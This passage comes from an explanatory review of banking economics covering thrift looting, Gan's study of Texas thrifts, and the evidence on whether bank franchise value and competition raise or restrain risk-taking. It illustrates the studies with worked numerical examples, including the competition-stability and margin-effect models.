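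The last explanation is looting. Akerlof and Romer's *Looting* (1993) distinguishes owners who gamble on success from owners who bankrupt a firm because they can take out more than it is worth. Unlike a gambler, who wants the borrower to repay, a looter cares little about repayment as long as the loan produces paper profits that the thrift can pay out as dividends or salaries. Looting therefore predicts loans that no one hoping for repayment would make. According to Leonhardt's summary of the argument, *The Looting of America's Coffers* (2009), the investors often failed to verify standard information about their borrowers.

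Accounting rules made it easy for thrifts to look profitable. The FDIC describes a developer who asks to borrow $1 million for two years at 12% interest, with a 4% fee. The thrift lends $1.28 million and pays itself the $240,000 of interest and the $40,000 fee out of the loan, so it can report a profit before the developer has paid anything. A growing thrift can also use the fees on new loans to hide old losses. At the fastest-growing thrifts, loan fees made up nearly all net income in 1983 and 1984.

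Falling franchise value and looting are compatible explanations for thrift losses. An owner deciding whether to loot compares what can be taken out now with what the thrift is worth as a continuing business, so a less valuable franchise makes looting more attractive. Lax accounting also makes looting more attractive by increasing the amount that can be taken out. How much of the total loss came from looting is uncertain. The FDIC says most thrifts were not riddled with fraud and puts more weight on greed, inexperience and bad lending to developers.

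### Gan's study of Texas thrifts

National totals cannot separate these causes, because they all worsened at about the same time. *Banking market structure and financial stability* (Gan, 2004) compares thrifts within Texas, where they shared the same economy and liberal state laws. It tests whether thrifts with less franchise value responded to a common shock by taking more risk.

The shock was the collapse of the Texas property market. Oil prices crashed in 1986, and a federal tax law that year made property less attractive to investors. By the end of 1987, house prices in Houston were more than 30% below their 1984 level. The average thrift's return on assets fell from 0.22% in 1984 to −0.22% in 1986.

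Like Marcus, Gan expects a bank whose existing assets no longer earn rents to go to one extreme or the other. Economists call this a "bang-bang" strategy. Suppose a thrift has assets worth 100, deposits of 100 and no capital. It can avoid risk altogether, or make an even bet that raises or lowers the value of its assets by 10 or 20. If it loses either bet, it fails and its owners lose the franchise as well. Leaving interest aside, its value to the owners is:

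| | Franchise value of 30 | Franchise value of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| No bet | 30 | 10 |
| Bet of 10 | 20 | 10 |
| Bet of 20 | 25 | 15 |

Owners with a franchise worth 30 should avoid risk, and those with one worth 10 should make the largest bet. The smaller bet is never the best choice, because it risks the whole franchise for half the larger bet's possible gain. After the shock, low-franchise thrifts should therefore have taken more risk and high-franchise thrifts less. Comparing the relationship between franchise value and risk before and after the shock also removes any bias of the same size in both periods.

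Gan measures risk in two ways. The first is a thrift's direct investment in property as a share of its assets. These stakes were small, but they often signaled much larger risks. A thrift might put $1,000 into a partnership with a developer and then lend the partnership the money to build. The second measure is brokered deposits, which a thrift could attract only by paying high rates and then had to invest at high returns. Both measures reflect managers' choices, whereas bad loans also reflect luck.

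The sample has 259 Texas thrifts in 1984. By 1987 their average risk had roughly doubled on both measures, while the average risk of thrifts in the rest of the country had changed little.

| Average share of assets | 1984 | 1987 |
|---|---|---|
| Direct property investment, Texas | 0.96% | 2.28% |
| Direct property investment, rest of the US | 0.24% | 0.33% |
| Brokered deposits, Texas | 3.96% | 7.68% |
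| Brokered deposits, rest of the US | 1.40% | 1.14% |

In Texas cities, the gap in direct property investment between the thrift at the 90th percentile and the one at the 10th also widened, from 2.38 to 9.00 percentage points. In cities elsewhere, it went from 0.23 to 0.35. Rural Texas thrifts showed no such change, probably because the overbuilding was mainly in cities. The gap could also widen if some thrifts took more risk and the rest did not change, so Gan needs to show how different thrifts changed their risk-taking.

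Gan measures franchise value by each thrift's return on assets in 1984. To reduce the error in this measure, Gan first predicts the return from the number of thrifts in the same town, the previous year's return, and characteristics of the thrift and the area. Thrifts in towns with more thrifts tended to have lower returns. Among the 187 urban thrifts, the coefficient on the logarithm of one plus the number of thrifts is −0.017, which implies that a second thrift in a one-thrift town would reduce the return on assets by about 0.7 percentage points, three times the average return. This supports the first half of the competition-fragility view, although the effect seems implausibly large.

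The predictions also explain little of the variation in returns, about 5% across all thrifts and 6% among urban ones. Current profit is always a poor guide to franchise value, and it was an even worse one in 1984 because the thrifts making the riskiest loans to developers were counting the fees as profit.

Gan then scores each thrift 0 if it reduced its risk between 1984 and 1987, 1 if it increased it and 2 if it failed. Urban thrifts with higher predicted returns had lower scores. The coefficient for direct property investment is −24.356, so a thrift with a predicted return half a percentage point higher scored about 0.12 lower. The coefficient for brokered deposits is −15.799, but it is not statistically significant by the usual standards. The evidence is stronger when Gan accounts for how much each thrift had borrowed, or leaves out the failed thrifts and corrects for their absence.

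Gan then follows the urban thrifts from 1984 to 1989 to test whether the link between franchise value and risk became more negative in the shock years of 1986 and 1987. It did for direct property investment, with a coefficient of −0.647, or −0.597 after allowing for differences in borrowing. For brokered deposits, the coefficient is −0.782, which is not statistically significant, or −2.300 with the same allowance, which is significant only at the 10% level. Gan finds no significant relationship between franchise value and the level of risk outside the shock years. This fits the theory, since thrifts with low franchise value may behave prudently until they run into trouble, but it also means the result depends entirely on two years in one state.

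A more serious concern is that Gan may not fully separate the effect of competition from that of the property bust. The number of thrifts in a Texas town depended almost entirely on its population density. Gan uses density and local population growth to predict franchise value, but does not control for them separately when estimating the effect of franchise value on risk. If the property bust was different in dense or fast-growing cities, the estimated effect of franchise value could include the effects of that difference. The absence of an effect in rural areas does not rule this out, because rural thrifts largely escaped the shock.

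The effect on property investment is also modest. During the shock, a thrift with a predicted return half a percentage point lower held about 0.3 percentage points more of its assets in direct property investments, relative to other years. By comparison, average holdings among urban Texas thrifts rose by 1.76 points between 1984 and 1987. Even this effect may have required loose supervision. Gan chose Texas partly because its thrifts could take almost as much risk as they liked, and cites work showing that regulators did not examine most of them between 1983 and 1985.

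Franchise value did not predict which thrifts failed. The 26 thrifts that failed during the period had predicted returns similar to those of the survivors. Gan suggests that regulators obscured the relationship by keeping weak thrifts open, which is plausible given what happened in the rest of the country. Still, the study provides better evidence that competition increased risk-taking than that it caused failures.

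## Do banks with more franchise value take less risk?

Gan's evidence that thrifts with less franchise value took more risk comes from one state and two bad years. Most other researchers have studied bank holding companies, firms that own one or more banks, because many of them have publicly traded shares. A share price reflects what investors expect a bank to earn, so researchers can use it to estimate franchise value without relying on current profit.

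### Keeley's explanation of the 1980s

Flat-rate deposit insurance gave American banks a reason to take risks from 1934 onwards, but it caused few serious problems until the early 1980s. An average of almost 100 banks a year failed in that decade, the highest rate in fifty years. Keeley (1990), in *Deposit Insurance, Risk, and Market Power in Banking*, proposed that valuable charters had kept banks cautious until growing competition reduced the charters' value, and that banks then chose riskier assets and held less capital.

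The working-paper version, *Deposit insurance, risk, and market power in banking* (1988), tests this on 85 large bank holding companies between 1970 and 1986. Keeley measured franchise value by Tobin's q:

q = (market value of the shares + book value of the liabilities) / book value of the assets.

A bank with book assets of 100, liabilities of 92 and shares worth 12 has a q of 1.04. If it had no franchise value and its accounts were accurate, its shares would be worth 8 and its q would be 1.

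The average q fell sharply in the 1970s and had recovered only partly by the mid-1980s. To connect this to competition, Keeley looked at how q changed when states loosened their rules on bank expansion. According to Furlong and Kwan, he found that q tended to fall when a state let banks expand more freely within its borders, but that admitting banks from other states had no statistically significant effect. The second result may be because banks from other states are potential buyers as well as competitors, and the prospect of a takeover raises share prices.

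Looser entry rules probably don't explain the whole fall. Rising interest rates in the 1970s also reduced the market value of older fixed-rate loans, which would have lowered q even if competition had stayed the same.

Keeley measured risk by the ratio of capital to assets, both at market value, and by the interest rate banks paid on large certificates of deposit, which are fixed-term deposits. Banks with a higher q had more capital and paid less interest on these certificates, so they looked safer on both measures.

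The result for capital is less informative than it seems, because a higher share price raises both q and the capital ratio. In the example, shares worth 12 give a capital ratio of 12/104, or 11.5%. If the shares fall to 8, q drops to 1 and the capital ratio to 8%, even though the bank has not changed its behavior. The result does show that banks with valuable charters did not reduce their other capital enough to offset the effect of the higher share price.

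The interest rate on large certificates of deposit has no such arithmetical link to q. Deposit insurance did not fully cover the largest certificates, so their holders had reason to demand higher rates from riskier banks. But these holders care about how likely they are to get their money back. They might accept a lower rate from a bank with good prospects because another bank would want to buy it if it got into trouble. In that case, the lower rate reflects the franchise's value to creditors and does not show that the bank has become more careful.

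### What Tobin's q includes

Gan divides the market value of a bank's assets into four parts:

market value = book value + rents on present assets + growth opportunities + government guarantee.

A bank's franchise value consists of rents on present assets, which are the extra profits from its existing business, and growth opportunities, which are the extra profits it can expect from expanding. Tobin's q also includes the value of the government guarantee.

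The table compares a cautious bank with one that holds the risky loans from the first section, which are equally likely to be worth 120 or 80. The risky bank's shares are worth 14, of which 6 comes from the guarantee.

| | Cautious bank | Risky bank |
|---|---|---|
| Book value of assets | 100 | 100 |
| Rents on present assets | 2 | 0 |
| Growth opportunities | 2 | 0 |
| Government guarantee | 0 | 6 |
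| Market value of assets | 104 | 106 |
| Deposits | 92 | 92 |
| Value of the shares | 12 | 14 |
| Tobin's q | 1.04 | 1.06 |
| Chance of failure | 0% | 50% |

Someone comparing these banks by q would conclude that franchise value makes banks riskier, even though the risky bank has none. Gan argues that predicting q from other variables, as the Texas study did with return on assets, would not remove the error. The guarantee is generally worth most to banks with little franchise value, so a variable that predicts franchise value will tend to predict the value of the guarantee too.

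Demsetz and colleagues point out that the guarantee makes it harder to find that banks with a high q are safer. A researcher who still finds this has, if anything, understated the effect, while a finding that banks with a high q are riskier might reflect only the guarantee.

Other errors can make franchise value look more protective than it is. Suppose a bank has 3 of bad loans that it has not yet written off. Its shares are worth about 5 instead of 8, and its q is 0.97. A change of 1 in the value of its loans changes the value of its shares by 20%, compared with 12.5% before. This bank has a low q, bad loans and a volatile share price, but it may simply have been unlucky. Gan therefore objects to using either bad loans or share-price volatility as a measure of risk.

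### Evidence that franchise value restrains risk

Demsetz and colleagues studied data from 1986 to 1994 on more than 100 bank holding companies, which together held just under half of American banking assets. They calculated q much as Keeley did, but left goodwill out of the book value of assets, because goodwill records what a bank has paid for other banks' franchises. The average q was 1.02, so franchise value averaged about 2% of assets. The highest q was 1.22.

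They measured risk mainly by the volatility of a company's weekly share returns over a year. They measured q at the start of the year, so that events during the year could not affect it. Among companies of similar size in similar local economies, volatility was about 3.6% lower for each additional percentage point of franchise value. By their estimate, the share returns of a company with franchise value worth 5% of its assets were about 18% less volatile than those of a company with none.

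These comparisons could still reflect lasting differences between companies, such as more conservative management. Demsetz and colleagues therefore also compared each company with itself in other years, and the effect was only slightly smaller, at 2.9% for each point.

Franchise value reduced risks that threaten the whole banking industry about as much as it reduced risks specific to one company. The researchers had expected that it might do less to restrain industry-wide risks, because the government is more likely to help when many banks are in trouble at once.

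Companies with more franchise value also held more capital, though the difference was small. The estimates imply that franchise value worth 5% of assets would raise the average capital ratio from 6% to about 6.4%. These companies also spread their lending more evenly across property, business, consumer and other loans. But they did not lend less overall or avoid business loans, which are relatively risky.

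Differences in capital account for only about a fifth of the effect on volatility. The rest should come from safer assets, but the balance sheets show only modest differences in lending. Some of the effect may come from companies that were already in trouble at the start of the year, whose shares were cheap and volatile. Measuring q in January does not fix this if investors have known about the bad loans since the autumn.

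Demsetz and colleagues also found that market concentration could not explain the relationship between franchise value and risk. Their study therefore supports the claim that franchise value restrains risk, but not the claim that competition had reduced franchise value.

Regulation can also reduce franchise value. González's *Bank Regulation and Risk-Taking Incentives* studied 251 banks in 36 countries and found that banks under stricter regulatory restrictions tended to have lower franchise value and take more risk. This fits the theory, although governments may also impose stricter rules where banks are already weak.

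### Booms, busts and better capital

The relationship between franchise value and risk can change with the business cycle. Saunders and Wilson (2001), in *An Analysis of Bank Charter Value and Its Risk-Constraining Incentives*, found that banks with more franchise value had higher capital ratios during economic expansions, but that this could reverse during contractions. They argue that q rises in an expansion because investors see opportunities for growth, and that a high q makes it easier for banks to raise new capital. On this account, the extra capital funds growth and is weak evidence that the owners have become more cautious.

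Saunders and Wilson also found signs that franchise value can come from high-risk activities. If so, a bank might have to give up some of its franchise value to become safer. The no-gambling condition does not allow for this, because in that model the bank avoids gambling to protect the profits it would earn by staying prudent.

In the United States, franchise value seems to have had less effect on bank risk after the early 1990s. In *Market-to-Book, Charter Value, and Bank Risk-Taking*, Furlong and Kwan (2005) studied banks from 1986 to 2003. They found that franchise value strongly restrained risk early in the period, when franchise values were low, but less so later, although franchise values had risen substantially. They suggest that in the later years banks held more capital, and investors and supervisors were better at making them pay for risk.

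The weaker effect may still be consistent with the theory. In the model of Hellmann and colleagues, extra franchise value changes a bank's choice only near the point where it is about to start gambling. More than half of the holding companies in Furlong and Kwan's data had shares worth less than their book value in June 1990, but almost none did by the end of 2003. An additional point of franchise value should matter more to a bank whose shares are worth less than book value.

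### Managers who do not own the bank

Shareholders lose a bank's franchise value if it fails, but managers decide how much risk it takes. Managers with small shareholdings may be more cautious than the owners would like, because their jobs depend on the bank's survival. Gorton and Rosen (1995), in *Corporate Control, Portfolio Choice, and the Decline of Banking*, consider why some managers might instead take too much risk.

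Gan describes an argument that bad managers may take excessive risks to convince shareholders that they are good managers, especially when the industry is unhealthy. Suppose a good manager can find safe borrowers who will pay 8%, but the safe borrowers a bad manager can find will pay only 6%. The bad manager can also report 8% by lending to riskier firms, and shareholders will not notice the difference until some of those firms default.

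Both this theory and the franchise-value theory predict that banks take more risk when banking becomes less profitable. They differ about well-capitalised banks. The owners of these banks gain little from leaving losses to the insurer, but the managers may still want to hide their own poor performance. Gan reports that Gorton and Rosen found these banks' risk choices inconsistent with the franchise-value theory.

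Demsetz and colleagues addressed this objection in a separate 1996 paper and found that franchise value still affected risk after they accounted for how much of the bank its managers owned. That makes it less likely that managers' ownership explains their main result, but the two incentives can coexist.

### Japanese banks after Basel III

After the 2008 financial crisis, international regulators agreed on stricter capital rules known as Basel III. If capital were enough to make banks cautious, the best-capitalised banks should have been the most careful under these rules. Kawamoto, Matsuda and colleagues tested this in *Franchise Value Matters* (2023), using data on loans to millions of small and medium-sized Japanese firms.

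Kawamoto and colleagues identified "low-return borrowers", firms that paid low interest rates given how financially weak they were. Bank lending to these firms had grown faster than lending to other firms, which the researchers attribute to low interest rates and increased competition between banks. Highly capitalised banks with low profits increased this lending more than banks with little capital did. The researchers conclude that a bank's future franchise value affects its risk-taking more than its present capital does.

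This is useful evidence that capital alone does not make banks careful. But lending to weak firms at low interest rates fits poorly with the gamble in Hellmann and colleagues' model, which has a high return if it succeeds. The most a bank can gain from one of these loans is the low interest. Banks with spare capital and few good customers may have been competing for business by charging too little. Past lending at such rates could also have caused the low profits.

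### De Nicolò's contrary result

In *Bank Risk-Taking and Bank Rents*, De Nicolò (2025) found that higher franchise value, by a standard measure, predicted less capital and a higher risk of insolvency in a large sample of American bank holding companies from 1995 to 2023. This contradicts the earlier findings by Keeley and by Demsetz and colleagues, and De Nicolò rejects the hypothesis that banks with more franchise value take less risk, at least for this sample.

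An earlier study with a broader sample reached a similar result. De Nicolò and Zotova (2022), in *Bank Risk and Bank Rents*, studied 1,136 publicly traded banks in 25 advanced economies between 1985 and 2017, 629 of them American. They measured risk by how close each bank was to insolvency, and related it to the previous year's q. They allowed the relationship to change direction at some level of q, which they estimated to be about 1. Above that level, a higher q predicted more risk.

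*Managerial Incentives, Market Power and Bank Risk taking* (2010), a study of 212 large American holding companies from 1997 to 2004, reports a U-shaped relationship, in which risk is lowest at intermediate levels of franchise value. This could partly reconcile the studies, because a study of banks with a low q could find that franchise value reduces risk, while a study of banks with a high q could find that it increases risk. Many of the banks in the earlier American samples had a q close to 1 or below it, whereas most banks had a higher q by the early 2000s. However, the U shape does not explain why the effect changes direction.

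De Nicolò and Zotova also estimated where franchise value came from. For loans, they calculated the interest rate that would just cover expected defaults and treated anything above it as a rent. Suppose the risk-free rate is 3%, and 2% of borrowers default and repay 60% of what they owe. A bank that charged the other borrowers 3.9% would earn the risk-free rate on average, so a bank that charges 5% earns a rent of about 1.1 percentage points. For deposits, the rent is the gap between the risk-free rate and the rate the bank pays. They used an option-pricing model to estimate the value of government guarantees.

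All of these rents were associated with a higher q, as was greater efficiency. In the 2025 paper, De Nicolò again finds that pricing power and guarantees are associated with a higher q, and also that banks with higher rents tended to have higher operating costs. Banks may therefore spend part of their income from market power on inefficient operations.

### Guarantees, growth and reverse causation

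The guarantee could explain both De Nicolò's result and why it differs between safe and risky banks. Taking slightly more risk adds little to the value of a safe bank's guarantee but endangers its franchise, while for a risky bank the guarantee may matter more. In *Are Bank Shareholders Enemies of Regulators or a Potential Source of Market Discipline?*, Park and Peristiani estimate the level of risk at which the guarantee starts to outweigh franchise value.

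It is less clear whether the guarantee is large enough to explain the result. Atkeson, d'Avernas and colleagues (2018), in *Government Guarantees and the Valuation of American Banks*, note that the market value of American banks' equity was close to its book value until the 1990s. The ratio of market to book value more than doubled between 1996 and 2007, then fell back to about 1 after the financial crisis. Other economists had attributed the fall to a loss of franchise value or profitability, and Atkeson and colleagues examine the role of guarantees.

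Furlong and Kwan's 2006 study gives some reason to doubt that guarantees caused the earlier rise. Among the very largest holding companies, greater size went with lower franchise value, and this pattern grew stronger between 1986 and 2003. If investors had increasingly counted on the government to rescue the biggest banks, size should have become more valuable. De Nicolò's finding that pricing power also raises q suggests that q measures more than the guarantee. But it does not show that pricing power itself makes banks riskier. To test that, a researcher would have to relate risk separately to the rents from pricing power.

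Growth is another possible explanation. A bank expanding quickly into new kinds of lending may have a high q because investors expect large profits, and may also be riskier because it has little experience with its new borrowers. De Nicolò and Zotova account for asset growth when they estimate how rents affect q. That helps separate rents from growth, but the q they use to predict risk still includes both.

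Risk can also raise q before it causes any losses. A bank that lends aggressively in a boom reports high profits for several years, and investors who mistake these for lasting rents will pay more for its shares. When the loans go bad, the high q will appear to have predicted the losses. Using the previous year's q doesn't rule this out, since risky loans often take longer than a year to default. De Nicolò's sample includes the boom before 2008 and the crisis that followed, so this explanation seems at least as plausible as the guarantee.

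A valuable franchise could also make a bank riskier by letting it borrow more. Martynova, Ratnovski and Vlahu (2014), in *Franchise value and risk-taking in modern banks*, ask why many banks with exceptionally valuable franchises lost so much on new financial instruments during the crisis. In their model, a bank takes risk by borrowing to invest in these instruments.

Suppose lenders will finance a bank as long as its capital and franchise value together equal 10% of its assets. A bank with capital of 8 and no franchise value can hold assets of 80. If it also has a franchise worth 4, it can hold 120. Its capital ratio is then 6.7% instead of 10%, so a smaller percentage loss on its assets makes it insolvent. This fits both parts of De Nicolò's result, less capital and more insolvency risk, even if the owners would rather avoid any given gamble.

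### The incentive and the outcome

In De Nicolò's own models, franchise value gives banks a reason to take less risk, as the competition-fragility view holds, but banks with more franchise value are not necessarily safer once everything else has adjusted.

One reason is that franchise values may be too small. Suppose a bank with capital of 8 can make an even bet that raises or lowers the value of its assets. Leaving interest aside, the owners gain from the bet only if the possible loss exceeds their capital and franchise value combined. In Demsetz and colleagues' sample, the average franchise value for a bank with assets of 100 is 2, so the owners would still accept any bet that could lose more than 10. They would make the risky loans in the table, which can lose 20, unless the franchise were worth at least 12. De Nicolò and Zotova reach a similar conclusion from two standard models of a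 bank with insured deposits, in which franchise value reduces risk only when rents are unrealistically high.

This calculation may understate how much franchise value deters risk-taking, because supervisors and lenders prevent banks from making the largest bets. A franchise worth 2 is small compared with a possible loss of 20, but it would deter a bank that could lose at most 10.

Another reason is that earning rents can draw effort away from risk management. In De Nicolò and Zotova's model of the whole industry, each bank divides its effort between the two. Higher rents increase the return on effort spent earning them, so risk management may suffer even though the bank has more to lose. In the long run, higher rents or weaker competition make banks riskier in this model. The result depends on how much a bank must neglect one activity to pursue the other. A bank that could use its extra income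 to hire more risk managers would face less of a conflict, although De Nicolò's finding on operating costs suggests that higher spending need not make a bank safer.

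## The competition-stability view and the margin effect

In most of the models so far, a bank chooses how risky its assets are. But most of a bank's assets are loans, and the borrowers decide what to do with the money. Boyd and De Nicolò (2005), in *The Theory of Bank Risk Taking and Competition Revisited*, argue that this can reverse the effect of competition. Banks with few rivals charge higher loan rates, borrowers who pay higher rates choose riskier projects, and the banks that lent to them become more likely to fail.

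An earlier version, *Bank Risk-Taking and Competition Revisited* (De Nicolò and Boyd, 2003), criticizes the older theory for leading regulators to encourage mergers in response to banking instability. If Boyd and De Nicolò are right, those mergers made banking less stable.

### Why an expensive loan makes a borrower take more risk

Suppose a firm borrows 100 and can choose between two projects. The safe project returns 115 with certainty. The risky one returns 116 nine times out of ten and nothing otherwise. The firm has limited liability, so if the risky project fails, the firm repays nothing and the bank loses the loan.

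| | Loan rate of 4% | Loan rate of 8% |
|---|---|---|
| Amount owed | 104 | 108 |
| Profit from the safe project | 11 | 7 |
| Expected profit from the risky project | 10.8 | 7.2 |
| The firm's choice | Safe | Risky |

The risky project pays the firm 1 more than the safe one if it succeeds, which is worth 0.9 on average. It also has a one-in-ten chance of losing the firm the profit it would have made from the safe project. The expected loss is 1.1 at a loan rate of 4% and 0.7 at 8%. The firm switches to the risky project at 6%, where the expected loss has fallen to 0.9. Choosing a riskier project because a loan has become more expensive is called borrower risk-shifting.

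The reasoning is the franchise-value argument applied to the borrower instead of the bank. A firm that keeps more of its profit has more to lose by failing. When banks compete, some of their profit goes to their borrowers, which makes the borrowers more careful and the banks less careful.

Higher loan rates can also increase defaults even if no borrower changes projects. Some borrowers cannot afford the payments, and some cautious ones never apply, which leaves the bank with a riskier set of applicants. Boyd, De Nicolò and Jalal (2007), in *Bank Competition, Risk, and Asset Allocations*, credit Stiglitz and Weiss (1981) with the insight that a bank's loan terms affect both who applies and what borrowers do.

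A bank that foresees all this may still charge the higher rate. Suppose it has no capital and pays 2% on its deposits. By charging just under 6%, it earns almost 4 on each loan of 100 for certain. At 8%, it earns 6 on each loan if its borrowers succeed. If they all succeed or fail together, the owners expect to earn 5.4 per loan, because they lose nothing when the loans go bad and the insurer repays the depositors. If the owners had to bear the whole loss, they would expect to lose 4.8 per loan at 8% and would keep the rate below 6%. Deposit insurance therefore matters in this example, even though the bank never chooses a risky asset directly.

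### The assumption that Boyd and De Nicolò replace

Boyd and colleagues describe the 2005 model as Allen and Gale's (2004) standard model of deposit competition, "modified in just one respect". In both models, a project returns S if it succeeds and nothing if it fails. The probability of success, p(S), falls as S rises, so projects with a higher S are riskier.

In the older model, the bank chooses S itself. If it pays depositors r_D, it maximises p(S)(S − r_D) on each unit it invests, which gives

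S + p(S)/p′(S) = r_D,

where p′(S) is the rate at which the probability of success changes with S. Boyd and De Nicolò let the borrower choose S instead. A borrower who pays the bank r_L maximises p(S)(S − r_L), which gives

S + p(S)/p′(S) = r_L.

The left-hand side of both equations increases with S, so a higher interest rate leads to more risk in either model. The equations differ only in which interest rate matters. More competition raises the rate banks pay depositors, which increases risk in the first model, but it also lowers the rate borrowers pay, which reduces risk in the second.

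In the second model, banks compete by deciding how much to lend. As the number of banks increases, total lending rises and the loan rate falls. Borrowers respond by choosing safer projects, and each additional competitor lowers the banks' probability of failure.

In *Bank Risk Taking and Competition Revisited*, Boyd, De Nicolò and Al Jalal (2006) call the bank's decision in the older models a "portfolio allocation problem", in which the bank chooses among assets whose risks and returns are given, as it would when buying government bonds. They argue that lending is an "optimal contracting problem", because the bank's terms affect how the borrower behaves. They place the models of Hellmann and colleagues and of Repullo among the older models that treat it as portfolio allocation.

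This seems a fair criticism of those models as descriptions of lending, but banks still make some choices themselves, including which borrowers to accept and how closely to monitor them.

### Weak points in the argument

The argument depends on banks charging more for loans when they have fewer competitors. This is likely in a model with identical banks, but a real market may have few banks because the efficient ones have grown. In *Bank Competition and Loan Market Risk Taking*, a master's essay reviewing this literature, Brown (2014) points out that larger banks may have lower costs and pass some of the savings on. Banks may also keep their rates low to discourage new competitors.

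The number of banks can be a poor measure of competition in the deposit market too. *The dichotomy of concentration and pricing power in banking* (Biswas and Koufopoulos, 2025) models banks that can credibly promise depositors only part of what their assets earn. If they become able to promise more, each bank offers a higher deposit rate and takes in more deposits, so fewer banks remain. This makes the market more concentrated, although banks may have less power over prices.

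The second weak point is the assumption that borrowers alone determine how risky the loans are. Arping cites later work in which loan competition can have the opposite effect when banks also control loan risk. When loan rates fall, existing customers may become more careful. But the bank also earns less from each loan that succeeds, so it has less to lose if a loan fails. It may then replace its customers with riskier ones, for example by lending to a more volatile industry.

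The model also fixes the size of each project. A firm that can borrow at 4% instead of 8% might borrow twice as much and owe the same interest, so the lower rate would protect it less than if it had borrowed the same amount as before. If the extra investment earns less than the original project, the firm could end up closer to default than before.

De Nicolò and Lucchetta (2011), in *Bank Competition and Financial Stability*, model the whole economy and find that perfect competition leads to the lowest feasible bank risk if banks screen and monitor borrowers efficiently enough, or if screening and monitoring become cheaper per loan as a bank grows.

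Boyd and colleagues get a narrower result when they let banks hold riskless government bonds as well as loans. They still predict that competition reduces failures once there are enough banks. With very few banks, perhaps one or two, there may be no lending at all. Each bank would want to charge such high interest that its borrowers would take extreme risks, and too many defaults would also cost it the profit it makes on cheap deposits. The bank therefore buys only bonds and can't fail.

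The older model's prediction also depends on its assumptions. Boyd and colleagues show in their 2006 draft that when the model includes bonds, it normally predicts that risk rises with competition. But the prediction reverses if banks settle on whichever outcome is most profitable for all of them, so neither side's conclusion follows from competition alone.

### Interest from the loans that do not default

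Boyd and colleagues admit that their prediction contradicts the common belief that thinner profit margins make banks riskier. They reply that this belief takes the riskiness of loans as given, whereas in their model borrowers choose safer projects when rates fall.

Their reply depends on how loans default in the 2005 model, where the projects either all succeed or all fail. Any positive margin keeps the bank solvent if they succeed, and no margin is enough if they fail, so a larger margin never saves a bank. In a real bank, some borrowers repay and others do not, and the interest from the good loans helps cover the losses on the bad ones.

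In *Does Competition Reduce the Risk of Bank Failure?*, Martinez-Miera and Repullo (2010) add the bank's income from borrowers who repay to the model. Lower loan rates still make borrowers safer, but they also reduce this income, and the resulting loss of safety is called the margin effect. They find that the relationship between competition and the risk of bank failure is generally U-shaped, with risk falling as competition first increases from monopoly and rising as it increases further.

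Suppose a bank has no capital and pays no interest on deposits, so the loan rate r is also its margin. It earns r on each unit lent to a borrower who repays, and loses a share λ of each loan that defaults. If a share x of the loans defaults, the bank earns r(1 − x) and loses λx. It fails if x exceeds

x̂ = r/(r + λ).

With λ = 0.45, a bank that charges 10% can survive until 18.2% of its loans default, while one that charges 5% can survive only until 10% do.

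The chance of reaching this limit depends on how much borrowers' fortunes move together. In the model, each borrower's success depends partly on the economy and partly on its own luck, and the correlation ρ measures the influence of the economy. A bank with many borrowers can ignore individual luck, because it averages out. If z describes the state of the economy and p is each borrower's probability of default, the share of loans that defaults is

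x = Φ[(Φ⁻¹(p) − √ρ·z)/√(1 − ρ)].

Here Φ(a) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below a, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse. A lower z means a worse economy and more defaults. The bank fails when z is low enough to push x above x̂, which happens with probability

q = Φ[(Φ⁻¹(p) − √(1 − ρ)·Φ⁻¹(x̂))/√ρ].

In the paper's numerical example, p = 0.01 + 0.5r, λ = 0.45 and ρ = 0.2. A borrower would default 1% of the time at a loan rate of zero, and each extra percentage point on the rate adds half a point. At a loan rate of 10%, p is 6% and the number inside the brackets is −1.66, so the bank fails with a probability of about 4.8%. The table repeats this calculation for other loan rates. Its failure probabilities are calculated from the paper's parameters and do not appear in the paper.

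| Loan rate | Each borrower's chance of default | Share of defaults at which the bank fails | Bank's chance of failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 31.0% | 57.1% | 7.1% |
| 40% | 21.0% | 47.1% | 4.9% |
| 20% | 11.0% | 30.8% | 4.1% |
| 10% | 6.0% | 18.2% | 4.8% |
| 5% | 3.5% | 10.0% | 6.8% |
| 2% | 2.0% | 4.3% | 12.5% |

Borrowers become safer in each successive row of the table, as Boyd and De Nicolò predict, but the bank becomes safer only until the rate falls to about 22%. Below that, its income shrinks faster than its losses do.

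The margin effect and the borrowers' response are both large, and the change in the bank's safety is the small difference between them. If the loan rate fell from 20% to 10% and borrowers did not respond, the bank's chance of failure would rise from 4.1% to 17.7%. The borrowers' safer choices reduce it to 4.8%. When the rate falls from 60% to 40%, the margin effect alone would raise the chance of failure from 7.1% to 16.8%, but the borrowers' response reduces it to 4.9%. A modest error in estimating how borrowers respond could therefore reverse the conclusion about whether a lower rate makes the bank safer.

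In the benchmark, the risk of failure is lowest with three banks. Martinez-Miera and Repullo describe the parameter values as illustrative, so the result doesn't show how many banks a country should have. American banks' net interest margin was 3.30% in 2025, which is near the bottom of the table. There the formula gives a chance of failure of roughly 9% to 10%, much higher than the rate at which real banks fail.

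### When the margin effect disappears

If borrowers' fortunes are perfectly correlated (ρ = 1), all the loans default together, so the bank's chance of failure equals each borrower's. That chance falls from 31% at a loan rate of 60% to 2% at a loan rate of 2%, and lower rates always make the bank safer. Boyd and De Nicolò assume this case.

If borrowers default independently, ρ equals 0 and a large bank knows in advance what share of its loans will default. At a loan rate of 10% that share is 6%, well below the 18.2% the bank can withstand, so it never fails. With these parameters, a bank is certain to fail if it charges less than about 0.6% and never fails if it charges more.

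Between these extremes, higher correlation strengthens the case for competition. Raising ρ from 0.2 to 0.5 lowers the safest loan rate from about 22% to about 8%, although the chance of failure at the safest rate rises from 4.1% to 9.8%. When a bank finds it harder to spread its risks, it can rely less on good loans to cover losses on bad ones, so it gains more from having careful borrowers.

For any correlation between 0 and 1, the margin effect dominates when competition is strong enough. As the loan rate approaches zero, borrowers still default 1% of the time, but the bank has almost no income to cover the losses. With ρ at 0.2, the bank's chance of failure is about 21% at a loan rate of 1% and 70% at a rate of 0.1%.

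These results apply to a bank without capital. If the owners put in k per unit lent, the bank fails only when the share of defaults exceeds (r + k)/(r + λ). The next table shows the same example with capital included, ignoring its cost.

| Loan rate | No capital | Capital of 2% | Capital of 8% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 7.1% | 5.9% | 3.1% |
| 40% | 4.9% | 3.8% | 1.7% |
| 20% | 4.1% | 2.8% | 0.8% |
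| 10% | 4.8% | 2.7% | 0.5% |
| 5% | 6.8% | 2.9% | 0.3% |
| 2% | 12.5% | 3.2% | 0.1% |

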